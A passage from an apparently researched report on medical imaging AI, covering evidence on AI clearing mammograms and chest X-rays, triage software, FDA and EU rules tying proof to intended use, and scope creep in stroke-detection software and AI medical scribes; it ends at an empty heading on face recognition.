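The Norwegian study, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, shows how much the miss rate depends on which cancers are counted. The AI would have cleared 1.8% of the cancers found at screening and 34.5% of the interval cancers, or 9.4% of all the cancers. Radiologists had already missed the interval cancers, so clearing those exams would not have lost any further detections. Many interval cancers are also invisible at screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists looked back at 46 of them and judged that 41% of the original exams were negative. The 1.8% figure therefore understates the AI's misses, but the 9.4% figure includes some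 cancers that nobody could have seen. Of the 107 screen-detected cancers the AI would have cleared, 12 were plain errors, because both radiologists had scored them at least 3 out of 5 for suspicion.

The Spanish trial is the closest to a real test of letting AI clear exams without a radiologist. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes two strategies that the trial applied to the same 31,301 women. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, Transpara labelled exams with scores of 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The AI strategy cut readings by 63.6% and found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for double reading. It found 54 cancers that double reading missed, but missed 24 that double reading found, including 11 in exams that Transpara had cleared. Recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5% of women, exceeding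 the trial's limit.

The extra cancers were found in the exams that people read with AI support, since clearing an exam cannot find a cancer. A product that does both can therefore report a net gain that hides the cancers missed through clearing. Eisemann and colleagues found that AI support raised detection by 17.6% when radiologists read every exam. In a calculation that assumed nobody read the exams tagged "normal", detection was still 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls were 15% lower. Clearing those exams would have missed 20 cancers among the 260,739 women in the AI group, a loss that a programme short of radiologists might accept.

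Clearing "normal" exams could miss more cancers than the AI group's results suggest. Radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 "normal" exams in the AI group and 0.23 in the control group. At the control group's rate, clearing would have missed about 36 cancers instead of 20. Radiologists in the AI group may have looked less carefully at exams they knew the software had tagged, since they spent 16 seconds or less on half of them. The difference could also reflect which exams they chose to read in Vara's viewer, or chance.

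The Spanish results also suggest that a threshold that works for one kind of image may not work for another. Nine of the 11 cancers in cleared exams were in tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a three-dimensional image. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* gives the workload reduction for each kind of exam. Those figures imply about one cancer per 1,000 tomosynthesis exams the AI labelled normal, compared with one per 5,400 ordinary mammograms. Eleven cancers are too few to measure the difference precisely, but a clinic that uses tomosynthesis should want its own evidence.

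These studies support the claim that clearing exams with AI misses few of the cancers radiologists would find. They cannot show whether interval cancers would rise if nobody read the cleared exams. In Spain, radiologists also read every exam in the ordinary way, so the trial could not compare interval cancers between the two strategies. MASAI did not test this either, because one radiologist still read each low-risk exam, although it used the same version of Transpara and the same definition of low risk. A direct test would randomly assign women to have their low-scoring exams read or left unread, then follow them for years. With a 20% limit like MASAI's, it would need roughly 100,000 women.

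Screening also catches some problems that software cannot detect from the image. In MASAI's AI group, 169 of the 1,110 recalls were for symptoms that women reported. A clinic that lets AI clear mammograms needs a separate way to follow up when a woman mentions a lump at her appointment.

### Clearing chest X-rays

The January 2026 review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* covers 11 studies of software that separates normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. Only two of the studies were prospective. The results below are calculated from the review's counts and come from four very different groups of people.

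| Where | X-rays | Share cleared | Abnormal X-rays cleared | Sensitivity | Share of cleared X-rays that were abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, general population | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1,011 of 3,033 | 66.7% | 0.1% |
| United Arab Emirates, visa applicants | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 749 of 19,632 | 96.2% | 0.1% |
| Singapore, hospital patients | 20,944 | 28.6% | 299 of 12,711 | 97.6% | 5.0% |
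| Denmark, hospital patients | 1,529 | 8.5% | 10 of 1,100 | 99.1% | 7.7% |

Because prevalence differed so much, only one in 1,000 of the X-rays that the Indian software cleared was abnormal, although it missed a third of the abnormal ones. The Danish software caught 99% of abnormal X-rays, but one in 13 of those it cleared was abnormal. A hospital therefore cannot rely on results from visa applicants. (The review gives the Danish share cleared as 28%, but that is the specificity.)

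The review's most impressive result, and the hardest to believe, comes from a prospective Russian study of 575,549 X-rays. The study reports that software cleared 54.8% of them, missed 290 abnormal ones and raised no false alarms. These figures imply that 45% of people in a general population had abnormal X-rays, far above the usual 1% to 20%. One possible explanation is that the study counted every X-ray the software did not clear as abnormal. The review's first author also led this study. The review concludes that such software is ready for clinical use, but it rates five of its 11 studies at high risk of bias.

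The counts also do not show how many of the missed X-rays a radiologist would have caught. To find out, a study would need to have the hospital's usual radiologists read the same X-rays without the software, then compare their results and the software's with a more reliable diagnosis.

The evidence is also incomplete for other diseases that may appear in the same image. Among the studies that list the abnormalities their software covered, the number ranges from nine to 75. High sensitivity for nine abnormalities does not show that the software would flag an X-ray with a tenth. A hospital also needs results for the patients it serves because, as Nash and colleagues point out, some studies have found lower sensitivity in minority ethnic groups.

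### Moving urgent scans up the queue

Trials of software that only reorders a queue should first measure whether doctors get results sooner. The lung-clot software shortened reporting times by 22 minutes during working hours, which is evidence that it can speed up reporting in a busy department. This does not show that patients were treated sooner or did better. A faster report changes little if the doctor has already started treatment because they suspected a clot, or if the report then sits unread.

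A trial must be very large to show that patients do better. Suppose 10% of patients with a condition die within a month, and faster reports would lower this to 9%. A trial would need about 13,500 patients with the condition in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one scan in ten shows the condition, the trial would need about 270,000 scans in total. A trial that measures time to treatment can be much smaller. If the standard deviation of that time is 60 minutes, about 565 patients in each group would be enough to detect a ten-minute improvement. For a condition such as stroke, where faster treatment is known to help, a shorter time to treatment may be adequate evidence of benefit.

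Such a trial should also record the longest waits and how long patients wait if the software does not flag them. In the Hamburg simulation, the longest waits grew even as the average fell.

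## How does medical device law tie proof to intended use?

Medical device law requires a maker to show that a product is safe and effective for its intended use. Two companies selling the same model for different uses may therefore need different evidence, depending on how regulators determine each product's intended use.

### How US law infers intended use

The US federal regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 21 CFR 801.4) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for a product's labelling. Regulators can infer this intent from how the company designs and distributes the product and from what it says, including in labels, advertisements and salespeople's remarks.

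Suppose a company labels its mammogram software "for triage only", but the software outlines suspected tumours and gives each one a probability of cancer. That design is evidence that the company intends the software for diagnosis. If a sales representative tells a hospital that it can leave unflagged exams unread, that is evidence of a rule-out use. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer* (2021) quotes the FDA's explanation that the intended-use rule's reference to design, added that year, reflects a longstanding policy. However, the National Law Review wrote of the earlier version of the rule that, with very few exceptions, courts had looked to the claims companies used to promote their products.

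The rule also limits a company's responsibility for what its customers do. A company's knowledge that doctors use its authorised device for another purpose does not by itself make that purpose an intended use. For example, a hospital could treat triage flags as diagnoses for years, with the company's knowledge, without changing the software's intended use. But a distributor that sells the software for diagnosis has to supply labelling for that new use.

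### Four kinds of imaging software

The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device. Class III devices usually need premarket approval, the most demanding review. A new type of device is class III by default, but its maker can ask for a lower class through the De Novo process. Later products of the same type can then use a simpler route, the 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

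Software that triages, detects or diagnoses from medical images is all in class II, so the special controls determine what a maker has to prove. The eCFR lists four types of imaging software with different tasks and tests.

| Type and section of 21 CFR | What the software does | Main proof of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Triage, 892.2080 | Tells clinicians that an urgent image is ready for review | Triage is effective, for example because clinicians review flagged images sooner |
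| Detection, 892.2070 | Marks parts of an image that may be abnormal | Readers do better with the software |
| Diagnosis of suspected cancer, 892.2060 | Describes how suspicious a lesion is | Readers do better with the software |
| Detection and diagnosis, 892.2090 | Finds, locates and describes abnormalities | Readers with the intended users' training and experience do better with the software |

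All four types leave the diagnosis to a clinician, so none covers software that clears exams without a clinician reading them. An American company with a rule-out product like Vara's would need premarket approval or a new device type. IDx-DR, which gives a result without a doctor reading the photographs, got a new device type through the De Novo route.

### The triage rule

The FDA created the triage type in February 2018 for ContaCT, Viz.ai software that checks CT scans for signs of stroke. Under 21 CFR 892.2080, such software notifies a designated list of clinicians that a time-sensitive image is ready. It may not mark, highlight or direct anyone's attention to a location in the image. If it did, it would also be doing the job of detection software, and a radiologist might search the outlined area and neglect the rest. The software still has some influence on the reading, because the radiologist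 knows from a flag that it found a possible problem.

The software also must not remove cases from the reading queue, so it cannot be used for rule-out. Finally, it must run alongside usual care, which is "the default option for all cases" under the rule. The law therefore requires that the patient still get the usual reading if the software crashes or misses a stroke.

Some products do less than the rule allows. Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage flags chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung or fluid around the lung. According to its clearance, quoted by Innolitics, the software sends no alert to specialists and doesn't reorder the queue. Radiologists see the flags on their workstations and can choose to open those images first.

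The order that created the type, FDA's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage* (2020), lists five risks:

- The software fails to flag an image that shows disease, which delays care or leads to the wrong care.
- Flagged images push other patients back.
- Someone uses the software on the wrong patients or with incompatible equipment.
- The software fails and gives late, wrong or no results.
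- Doctors use the flags to interpret images or to help with a diagnosis.

For each risk, the FDA relies on testing and labelling. Labelling is a weak way to stop doctors from using flags for diagnosis. The ban on marking images is probably more effective, although the FDA still had to remind doctors of the limits of triage in a later letter about stroke software.

To get clearance, a maker must describe its algorithms and their limitations, set out its tests in advance, and report how well the software performs alone. It must show that triage is effective, and test enough cases from important groups, such as patients with related diseases, to estimate performance for each. It must also analyse hazards and document its software testing. The label must describe the patients, users, compatible equipment, test results and situations in which the software may fail.

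The FDA recognises that prioritising flagged images delays other patients, but the rule's only example of evidence is a shorter time to review for the flagged images. A maker could produce that evidence without measuring how much longer other patients wait, even though the earlier simulation of brain scans suggests that these delays can be long.

For some triage software, developers can even show accuracy instead of time saved. The entry in FDA's *Product Classification* for software that prioritises lesions bases effective triage on high sensitivity and specificity, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) above 95%. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A high AUC makes faster care possible, but the benefit also depends on how busy the department is. The lung-clot software discussed earlier made no clear difference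 at night, when its accuracy was presumably much the same.

RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide from a society of regulatory professionals, describes the evidence behind one clearance. The maker of the BriefCase software tested it on 619 chest X-rays, 139 of which showed a collapsed lung. Sensitivity was 94.2%, specificity 90.8% and AUC 0.969, and the software sent its notification after 13.1 seconds. That is quick, but the test doesn't show that a radiologist opens the image sooner. Collapsed lungs were also much more common in the test set than in most hospital populations. About 75% of the flags in the test were correct, but only about 9% would be if 1% of patients had a collapsed lung.

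### What changes if the software diagnoses

If the same model helps with diagnosis, its maker must show that doctors make better judgements with it. The usual test is a reader study, in which doctors judge the same images with and without the software. For Chest-CAD, which marks and describes abnormalities on chest X-rays, RAPS reports a test of the software alone on 20,000 X-rays and a study of 24 readers on 238 cases. If every reader judged every case both ways, the study needed 11,424 readings. Without a reader, Chest-CAD had a sensitivity of 90.8% and a specificity of 88.7%, both slightly below BriefCase's. These figures do not rank the two products, which looked for different things, but they show that the extra proof is required because of the software's role and not because of any weakness in the model.

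The rule for software that both detects and diagnoses is particularly strict about the readers in a study, who must match the intended users in clinical training, certification and years of experience. A maker that wants to sell to emergency doctors can't rely on a study of experienced radiologists. If the software points to locations, the maker must also test whether they are correct.

A reader study can show whether doctors follow the software's wrong advice or ignore its good advice, which no test of the software alone can measure. The setting is still artificial, because readers know they are in a study and usually see far more disease than in ordinary work.

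### When advice to doctors is exempt

Some software that advises doctors needs no FDA review because it is not legally a device. A law from 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts decision support software that meets all of four criteria. The FDA explains how it interprets them in guidance dated 29 January 2026, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). In brief, the maker must intend the software to:

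1. avoid acquiring, processing or analysing medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from other measuring systems;
2. display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline;
3. support or give recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
4. let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

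The first criterion excludes every system in this report that reads mammograms, X-rays or scans, whatever its role. It also means the input can matter as much as the output. The FDA doesn't intend to regulate software that drafts a summary and a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, provided a professional reviews and finalises the draft. It does regulate software that gets those findings from the image. Similarly, the FDA treats one blood sugar result as medical information, but a series of readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern. The third criterion excludes software that advises patients.

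The 2026 revision mainly changed how the FDA treats software that gives a single recommendation. Under the previous guidance, from 2022, software that gave a specific diagnosis or a risk score for a particular disease failed the third criterion. The FDA still reads the criterion as calling for options, but now says it will not enforce device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. Under this policy, known as enforcement discretion, the software remains a device in law, so the FDA could resume enforcement without a change in the statute.

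Time pressure can remove this protection, as three pairs of examples from the guidance show.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a pathway for acute back pain from trauma, where the patient may need immediate treatment |
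| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate changes in care |

In the cardiovascular example, both versions of the software use the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. A doctor who learns that a patient has a high long-term risk can check the inputs, read the supporting studies and discuss treatment at the next appointment, but has to act quickly if the software warns that the patient may have a heart attack today. The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The 29 January version of the guidance replaced one issued on 6 January and deleted leftover references to time-critical decisions, which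 makes it clearer that time pressure is relevant mainly to the fourth criterion.

The FDA also argues that automation bias increases when doctors must act urgently. The evidence for this is mixed, as the earlier pathology experiment showed, but the FDA's main argument doesn't depend on this claim, because even a sceptical doctor needs time to check advice.

The guidance gives no cutoff between 24 hours and the longer term. It treats software that predicts heart failure hospitalisation from daily measurements as regulated, but the maker of a 30-day risk score would have to judge from examples whether the score is regulated too. A maker might also be tempted to describe a model that identifies patients in immediate danger as a long-term risk score.

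### Can doctors really review the advice?

The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the intended users and patients, listing the inputs, and explaining in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. It also recommends that the software show the doctor facts relevant to the individual patient, including which data are missing.

One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the written report and the rest of the patient's record. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and doctors have plenty of time to consider its suggestions. The FDA would still regulate it, because doctors can't see which information it used, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which factors most influenced the result. If the maker disclosed all this adequately, the software could be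 exempt, with disclosure to doctors replacing the FDA's own check on the evidence.

Disclosure may not be enough to achieve that. The criterion concerns whether a doctor can review the advice, and the FDA says only that some makers may need to test this with users. The dermatology study discussed earlier suggests that an explanation can also make a doctor more confident in bad advice.

The argument for the 2026 change is that the old policy encouraged clumsy design. If one antibiotic is clearly right, listing two worse ones to avoid regulation doesn't help the patient. An industry group, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, petitioned the FDA in 2023 to withdraw the old guidance, arguing that it went beyond the statute. The argument against the change is that a list reminds the doctor that there is a choice, while a single recommendation is easier to accept without thinking. The maker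 also has to judge whether only one option is medically appropriate, and it does so before the FDA has seen any evidence. On balance, the change seems reasonable for slow decisions with well-understood inputs, but it would be safer if makers had to test how often doctors catch wrong recommendations.

### Proof for one task does not carry over

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, a company that makes radiology software, asked the FDA to let experienced makers skip the 510(k) for new products of the four imaging types. Under the terms described in FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025), a company would need an earlier clearance for triage software to launch new triage software without review. For the other three types, a clearance for any one of them would be enough, so a company that had only made detection software could launch diagnostic software. The company would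 also have to monitor its products after launch and train users, and the existing special controls would still apply.

The FDA had 180 days to answer the petition before the law would have treated it as granted. It refused on 1 April 2026, with less than three weeks left. As Carey reports, the agency held that detection and diagnosis need different methods of evaluation. A detection test measures whether the software finds the abnormalities in an image, while a diagnostic test measures whether it correctly scores a finding the user has already picked out. Software could be excellent at finding lumps but poor at telling which are cancerous. Expert markings on the images may be enough to test detection, but testing diagnosis usually requires biopsy results.

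The FDA also argued that a clearance shows that one product met the standard, but is weak evidence that the maker's methods would suit the next product. It noted that, over several years, it had put on hold every application that it eventually cleared under one product code for this kind of software. The reasons always included problems with the test methods or results, and many of the makers already had an authorised product.

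In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, its reply to the refusal, Harrison.ai uses the same figure to argue instead that if every application runs into trouble, the FDA should re-examine what it asks for. The holds are strong evidence against the petition's premise that an earlier clearance makes review unnecessary, but they could also mean that the FDA's requirements are unclear or excessive. To find out, we would need to know how many makers found real faults in their software while answering the FDA's questions, and how many only reformatted their data.

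Radiologists had mixed views of the petition. The Radiological Society of North America recognised the problems it raised but opposed the exemption as inadequate and potentially harmful. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) warned that one clearance does not prove competence with other body areas or types of scan, and that some makers might choose the wrong product code. It added that hospitals would have to do more testing without being paid for it, which small practices could hardly afford.

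The college was more open to dropping reader studies. It suggested that the FDA could rely on tests of the software alone if its use is restricted to doctors qualified to interpret images unaided. Harrison.ai supports a similar idea, arguing that clinicians routinely verify AI recommendations and that reader studies are expensive. But in the experiments on automation bias described earlier, even experienced radiologists adopted wrong suggestions. Tests of the software alone would miss this effect, so reader studies are worth keeping for software that influences diagnosis. Regulators could accept cheaper designs for these studies.

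### Changes approved in advance

The FDA pointed Harrison.ai to an existing alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews this plan for future updates along with the product. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. According to Jha, in *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, a plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. Any change outside the plan that would normally need FDA review still needs it.

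For example, the maker of triage software might plan to retrain its model on images from a new scanner. The plan would specify how many new images to test and the lowest acceptable sensitivity, and the maker could release the update only if the retrained model passed. The maker could not use this plan to add tumour outlining, which is a different task and needs different proof.

In June 2026 the FDA published rules for a device type that includes such a plan. The Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) covers software that takes measurements from images. The classification stems from a 2022 application for a program that measures how well the heart pumps blood. The FDA identified two risks specific to the plans: an approved change could make the software less accurate, and users could misunderstand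 what has changed. Makers must therefore assess the risks of each planned change, and the label must include a version history and explain how users will learn of updates. These requirements would matter for software like Transpara, where an upgrade can change which women get a second reader.

Harrison.ai welcomes these plans but argues that they don't solve its main problem, the cost of proving that software can recognise many different conditions. It is right, and this limit is largely deliberate. A plan saves the maker from repeating paperwork, but the FDA still decides in advance what evidence each change needs.

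### The international grid and Europe's Rule 11

Other regulators tie scrutiny to intended use by sorting software into risk levels. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published a grid that rates software by how important its information is and how serious the patient's condition is, from category I (lowest risk) to category IV (highest). European guidance later matched each cell of the grid to a class under EU law, where class III is the highest.

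| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV (EU class III) | III (EU class IIb) | II (EU class IIa) |
| Serious | III (EU class IIb) | II (EU class IIa) | I (EU class IIa) |
| Non-serious | II (EU class IIa) | I (EU class IIa) | I (EU class IIa) |

Triage usually counts as driving clinical management, since it guides what happens next. Software that flags suspected strokes is therefore in category III, and software that diagnoses them is in category IV. The US puts triage and diagnostic imaging software in the same class but applies different special controls to each. This approach is more specific about evidence than the grid, whose categories don't indicate whether a maker should measure waiting times or recruit readers.

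Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation sets the EU classes. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body is in class IIa, or IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

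The class largely determines who checks the evidence. Makers of class I software can generally certify it themselves, while higher classes need a review by a notified body, an independent organisation that EU countries authorise to assess devices. Six of the nine cells in the table are in class IIa. Software that only informs the care of a minor rash therefore needs outside review, as does software that informs decisions in an emergency. Rule 11 is simple and cautious, but makers of low-risk software gain little under it from limiting the software's role.

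In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of the regulation that would move some software into lower classes. Rule 11 continues to apply in its present form unless the European Parliament and the EU's member governments adopt the change. A lower class would cut costs for makers of simple tools, but it would leave more of them to judge their own evidence.

### Do makers choose narrow claims to avoid proof?

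A company can often choose which claim to make for a model, and the law gives it a reason to choose the one that is easiest to prove. Selling chest X-ray software for triage may require a test on a few hundred images, while selling it for diagnosis also requires a reader study. A company might therefore choose triage even if it expects many doctors to treat the software's flags as a second opinion.

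Up to a point, the law should work this way. A company that sells software only to reorder a queue, and designs it so that it can do little else, exposes patients to fewer harms and should have to prove less. The incentive also discourages companies from claiming abilities they haven't tested.

Narrow claims can also deprive patients of useful functions. Harrison.ai says that makers remove findings or narrow their products' uses in response to regulators, and that the FDA doesn't systematically track this. Harrison.ai's own US clearances cover 13 conditions on chest X-rays and brain scans, but the company argues for systems that check for more than 100. Some of the missing functions might help patients, though others might fail a proper test. If the FDA recorded what makers removed during review and why, it would be easier to tell whether the burden of proof is too high.

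The more serious problem arises when a device is used more widely than its maker claims. The law offers some protection, since the FDA can treat a product's design as evidence of a wider intended use, and the triage rule forbids the features that would be most useful for diagnosis. But a company that keeps its advertising and design within the claim can know about wider use without having to prove that it is safe. Vague labels make this easier. The American College of Radiology notes that some statements of intended use don't distinguish the doctors who should interpret the results from other staff who handle the software.

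Regulators could close much of this gap by requiring evidence about the misuse they already expect. The FDA lists diagnostic use of triage flags as a known risk, so it could ask makers to test whether radiologists who see the flags miss more disease in unflagged images. That would take a reader study, so makers would have much less to gain from calling a diagnostic aid a triage tool.

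## How have systems come to be used beyond their defined task?

Scope creep is the use of a system for tasks, people, settings or decisions outside its intended use. It usually starts without anyone deciding to break the rules, as when a hurried doctor takes a missing alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, or a software update adds a button that suggests diagnoses. Examples include systems for stroke triage, medical note-taking, face recognition and driver assistance. The evidence of harm is much stronger for the last two.

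### Stroke software as an all-clear

A large vessel occlusion is a blockage in one of the brain's large arteries and a common cause of stroke. Triage software alerts doctors to CT scans that may show one, but under the US triage rule every scan stays in the queue for a radiologist.

In *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to health care providers, the FDA warned that some of them might not know how limited the software's task is. It reminded them that a patient may have a blocked artery even if the software raises no flag, and that some products check only certain arteries. The FDA based the warning on "information from real-world use", but it reported no injuries and gave no figures for how often doctors misused the software.

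In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, neuroradiologist Vivek Bansal suggested that any over-reliance on AI may come from stroke teams trying to act quickly, because brain cells die while they wait. The surgeons and neurologists on these teams know the brain's arteries well but may not study CT scans as closely as a radiologist does. Tiny branches are also hard to follow from slice to slice on a smartphone in a bright room.

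Whether it is safe to rely on the absence of a flag depends on the artery. The main targets are the internal carotid artery and M1, the first segment of the middle cerebral artery. M2 is the next segment, after the artery branches. Kunst and colleagues (2023) studied how such software performs in routine use, testing a different product at each of two hospitals. *Performance of An Automated Algorithm in Large and Medium Vessel Occlusion Detection* (Sriwastwa, Aziz and colleagues, 2024) and *AI software detection of large vessel occlusion stroke on CT angiography* (2023) both tested software from Viz.ai. The table gives the sensitivity in each study.

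| Study | Carotid and M1 | With M2 added | With more vessels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunst, hospital A | 85.3% | 68.5% | 59.9% (all proximal vessels) |
| Kunst, hospital B | 90.7% | 76.4% | 59.4% (all proximal vessels) |
| Sriwastwa, 3,576 patients | 91% | 74% | 65% (medium vessels) |
| *AI software detection*, 1,822 scans | 93.8% | 74.6% | Not reported |

In the main vessels, the products performed roughly as a triage tool should, although sensitivity at hospital A was almost 12 percentage points below the manufacturer's reported 97%. When Kunst and colleagues counted every proximal vessel, including those at the back of the brain, both products missed about four in ten blockages. These patients wait for an ordinary reading if the software only orders the queue, but they get false reassurance if the stroke team treats the missing flag as an all-clear.

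The software produced no result for some scans, including 79 of 704 at hospital A and 20 of 642 at hospital B. A doctor who sees only alerts can't tell a scan that the software couldn't process from one that it judged clear.

Misuse can also feel safe when it rarely leads to a mistake. In the study of 1,822 scans, the software missed about a quarter of the carotid, M1 and M2 blockages. But because most patients had no blockage, 97.6% of the scans it didn't flag had none in those vessels (its negative predictive value). A doctor who took every unflagged scan to be clear of these blockages would seldom be wrong, and could easily conclude that checking was a waste of time.

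A better measure for this purpose is the negative likelihood ratio, which is the factor by which a missing flag changes the odds of disease:

$$LR^- = \frac{1-\text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity}}$$

For blockages in the main and medium vessels, Sriwastwa and colleagues' figures give a negative likelihood ratio of 0.35/0.93, or about 0.38. If 15% of patients have such a blockage, about 6% of unflagged patients still have one. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no statistically significant overall result for this ratio, so the studies it pooled don't establish how much reassurance the absence of a flag should give.

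Adding a second product may not help much. Ha, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPID CTA versus JLK LVO for large vessel occlusion detection*, compared two on 176 patients in South Korea, 53 of whom had a blockage. Each product missed nine, and six of the missed patients were the same, all with M2 blockages. If the errors had been independent, the products would have shared only one or two misses. Other vessels often carry blood around an M2 blockage, which can hide it from both programs. (One of the researchers works for the maker of JLK LVO, but the shared misses don't favour either product.)

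None of these studies shows that using the software beyond its defined task injured a patient. They count the blockages the software missed. To prove injury, researchers would have to find patients who were treated late because a doctor took the absence of a flag to mean there was no blockage. The harm also depends on whether treating the missed blockage would have helped. Removing a clot from a main artery is highly effective, but two randomised trials published in 2025, ESCAPE-MeVO and DISTAL, found no benefit from removing clots in medium and smaller vessels. The FDA's letter is evidence that some doctors misunderstood the software, and the accuracy studies show why acting on that misunderstanding would be dangerous.

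The FDA responded by working with manufacturers to explain the intended use to doctors. In July 2023, it added Kunst and colleagues' study to the letter without changing its recommendations.

### Note-taking software that suggests diagnoses

AI scribes record a consultation and write the clinical notes. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a tool that only transcribes notes would probably fall outside FDA oversight in the US, but the agency could regulate any function that suggests diagnoses or treatments. Other countries make a similar distinction, and many scribes now make such suggestions.

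The best evidence comes from Australia. In July 2025 its regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), reported that users said AI medical scribes "frequently propose diagnosis or treatment options" beyond those the clinician had identified, according to RACGP's *TGA weighs in on AI discussions*. Developers still maintained that their products only summarised notes. The TGA then identified about 100 suppliers, received 40 replies to a voluntary survey and examined the 12 most widely used scribes, according to Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026). Eight had functions that probably made them medical devices, two needed more investigation, and two were unlikely to be devices. The review covers the products that most Australian users have, but it doesn't show how common the problem is among the smaller suppliers.

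The step from writing notes to giving advice can be small. Guidance from the TGA allows an unregulated scribe to display reference information, but not to use it to suggest a treatment for a particular patient. The scribe may check a form for empty fields, but it becomes a medical device if it recommends an investigation that the clinician hadn't mentioned. An update can add either kind of recommendation without changing how the rest of the product looks.

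A maker can also turn a scribe into a medical device by advertising it differently. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from the British device regulator, describes two scribes that only summarise conversations. Only the one its maker advertises as guiding diagnosis is a device. A disclaimer doesn't exempt a scribe that has a diagnostic feature. In another MHRA example, a scribe offers "generated insights" that include diagnoses, and it is a device despite a warning that the insights don't replace ordinary methods of diagnosis.

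Generative AI makes the definition of a system's task harder to enforce. An AI scribe, for example, may add a diagnosis that nobody asked for. The MHRA says that such an unintended output doesn't by itself give the product a new intended purpose, but it expects makers to design products that stay within their stated purpose. This seems fair to a maker whose product occasionally errs. But if a scribe regularly suggests diagnoses, doctors will come to expect them, and the MHRA also tells makers to consider what a reasonable user would expect.

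Regulators have disagreed about whether AI scribes that summarise are medical devices. In April 2025, according to PharmiWeb, NHS England classed them as such. In July 2026, the MHRA said that a scribe intended only to summarise a consultation for a clinician's review was not a medical device. *AVT* (2026), by the law firm Mills & Reeve, describes the MHRA guidance as a clarification of existing law, but the practical effect was large for a company that had followed the 2025 position.

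The British and Australian guidance also differs slightly on software that drafts letters from a patient's record. Both treat it as administrative, but the TGA adds that it must not decide which parts of the record are relevant. That is difficult to avoid, since a summary of a long record has to leave something out. If the summary omits an old allergy, the doctor may make a worse decision even though the software made no recommendation.

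There is good evidence that scribes make errors, but much less that their added features have hurt patients. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study in which Lukac and colleagues compared two scribes with usual note-taking. Both scribes led to some improvement in measures of burnout but still produced clinically significant inaccuracies. These errors arose in the scribes' original task, so they would matter even without scope creep. In August 2026, England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body opened an investigation into how scribes have contributed, or could contribute, to patient harm. According to Mills & Reeve, it expects to report in summer 2027.

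By August 2026 the TGA had moved from education to enforcement. *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (The Medical Republic, 2026) reports that Tracey Duffy, a senior official, said the TGA's review had found "scope creep", AI that influenced clinicians' decisions, and a lack of monitoring. A company whose scribe now counts as a medical device must stop supplying it until it is registered, remove the medical function, or show that it qualifies for the decision support exemption. *Software and AI compliance and reforms* (Harradine, 2026) lists possible sanctions ranging from warning letters to criminal prosecution.

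Hospitals and health services also want scribes to do more. In *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, NHS England tells hospital boards to review any change in function that could alter a product's legal status. It also tells them to buy scribes that connect to the patient record, and expects scribes to eventually support orders for medicines and tests. In the US, *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the scribe company Abridge has extended decision support across more than 300 health systems. Adding functions openly is not misuse, but the new functions need their own evidence, which a hospital's experience with the notes doesn't provide.

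### Face recognition leads that became arrests

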